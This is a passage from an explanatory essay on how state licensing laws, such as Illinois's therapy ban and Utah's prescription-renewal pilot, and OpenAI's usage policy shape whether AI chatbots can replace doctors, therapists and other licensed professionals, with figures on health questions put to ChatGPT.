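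The supervision view has been the most accurate about the law. Illinois prohibits software from practising therapy but lets therapists use it, so its ban is also a supervision rule. The shortage view gets some support from Utah, where officials justified the pilot partly by patients' difficulty in getting renewals, but the therapy bans count against it. The discontinuity view predicted that AI would overcome the barriers that stopped offshore firms, but the licensing barrier has held so far. Differences between states may also slow the spread of autonomous services. Anderson told Newsweek that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that small states are "not worth it", yet the shortage view predicts that AI will be most welcome in small states with few doctors.

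### What people ask chatbots anyway

The discontinuity view does much better at predicting what people do. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that health made up more than 5% of its messages. At Epoch AI's estimate of 4 billion messages a day, that would be about 200 million health messages. Americans make roughly 3 million visits a day to doctors' offices. The two figures are not directly comparable, since ChatGPT's users are all over the world and one problem can take many messages, but the gap is large enough to show that consulting software has become ordinary. Utah's first two phases, by contrast, cover 1,250 patients.

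OpenAI's rules are stricter than most states' laws. Since October 2025 its usage policies have prohibited customised advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI can easily apply this rule to a business that builds a product on its models. The rule does little to stop a person from describing a rash to ChatGPT, and enforcing it strictly would drive away millions of users.

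Whether advice from software can replace a professional depends largely on whether the law lets people do the task for themselves. People may file their own tax returns, write their own wills and represent themselves in court, and unauthorised-practice rules do not stop them from using a chatbot to do it. In these areas, clients can use software instead of a professional, at their own risk. But patients cannot prescribe their own antibiotics, and few owners can approve their own bridge. However good the chatbot's advice is, they still need a licensed person, or a change in the law, before they can act on it.
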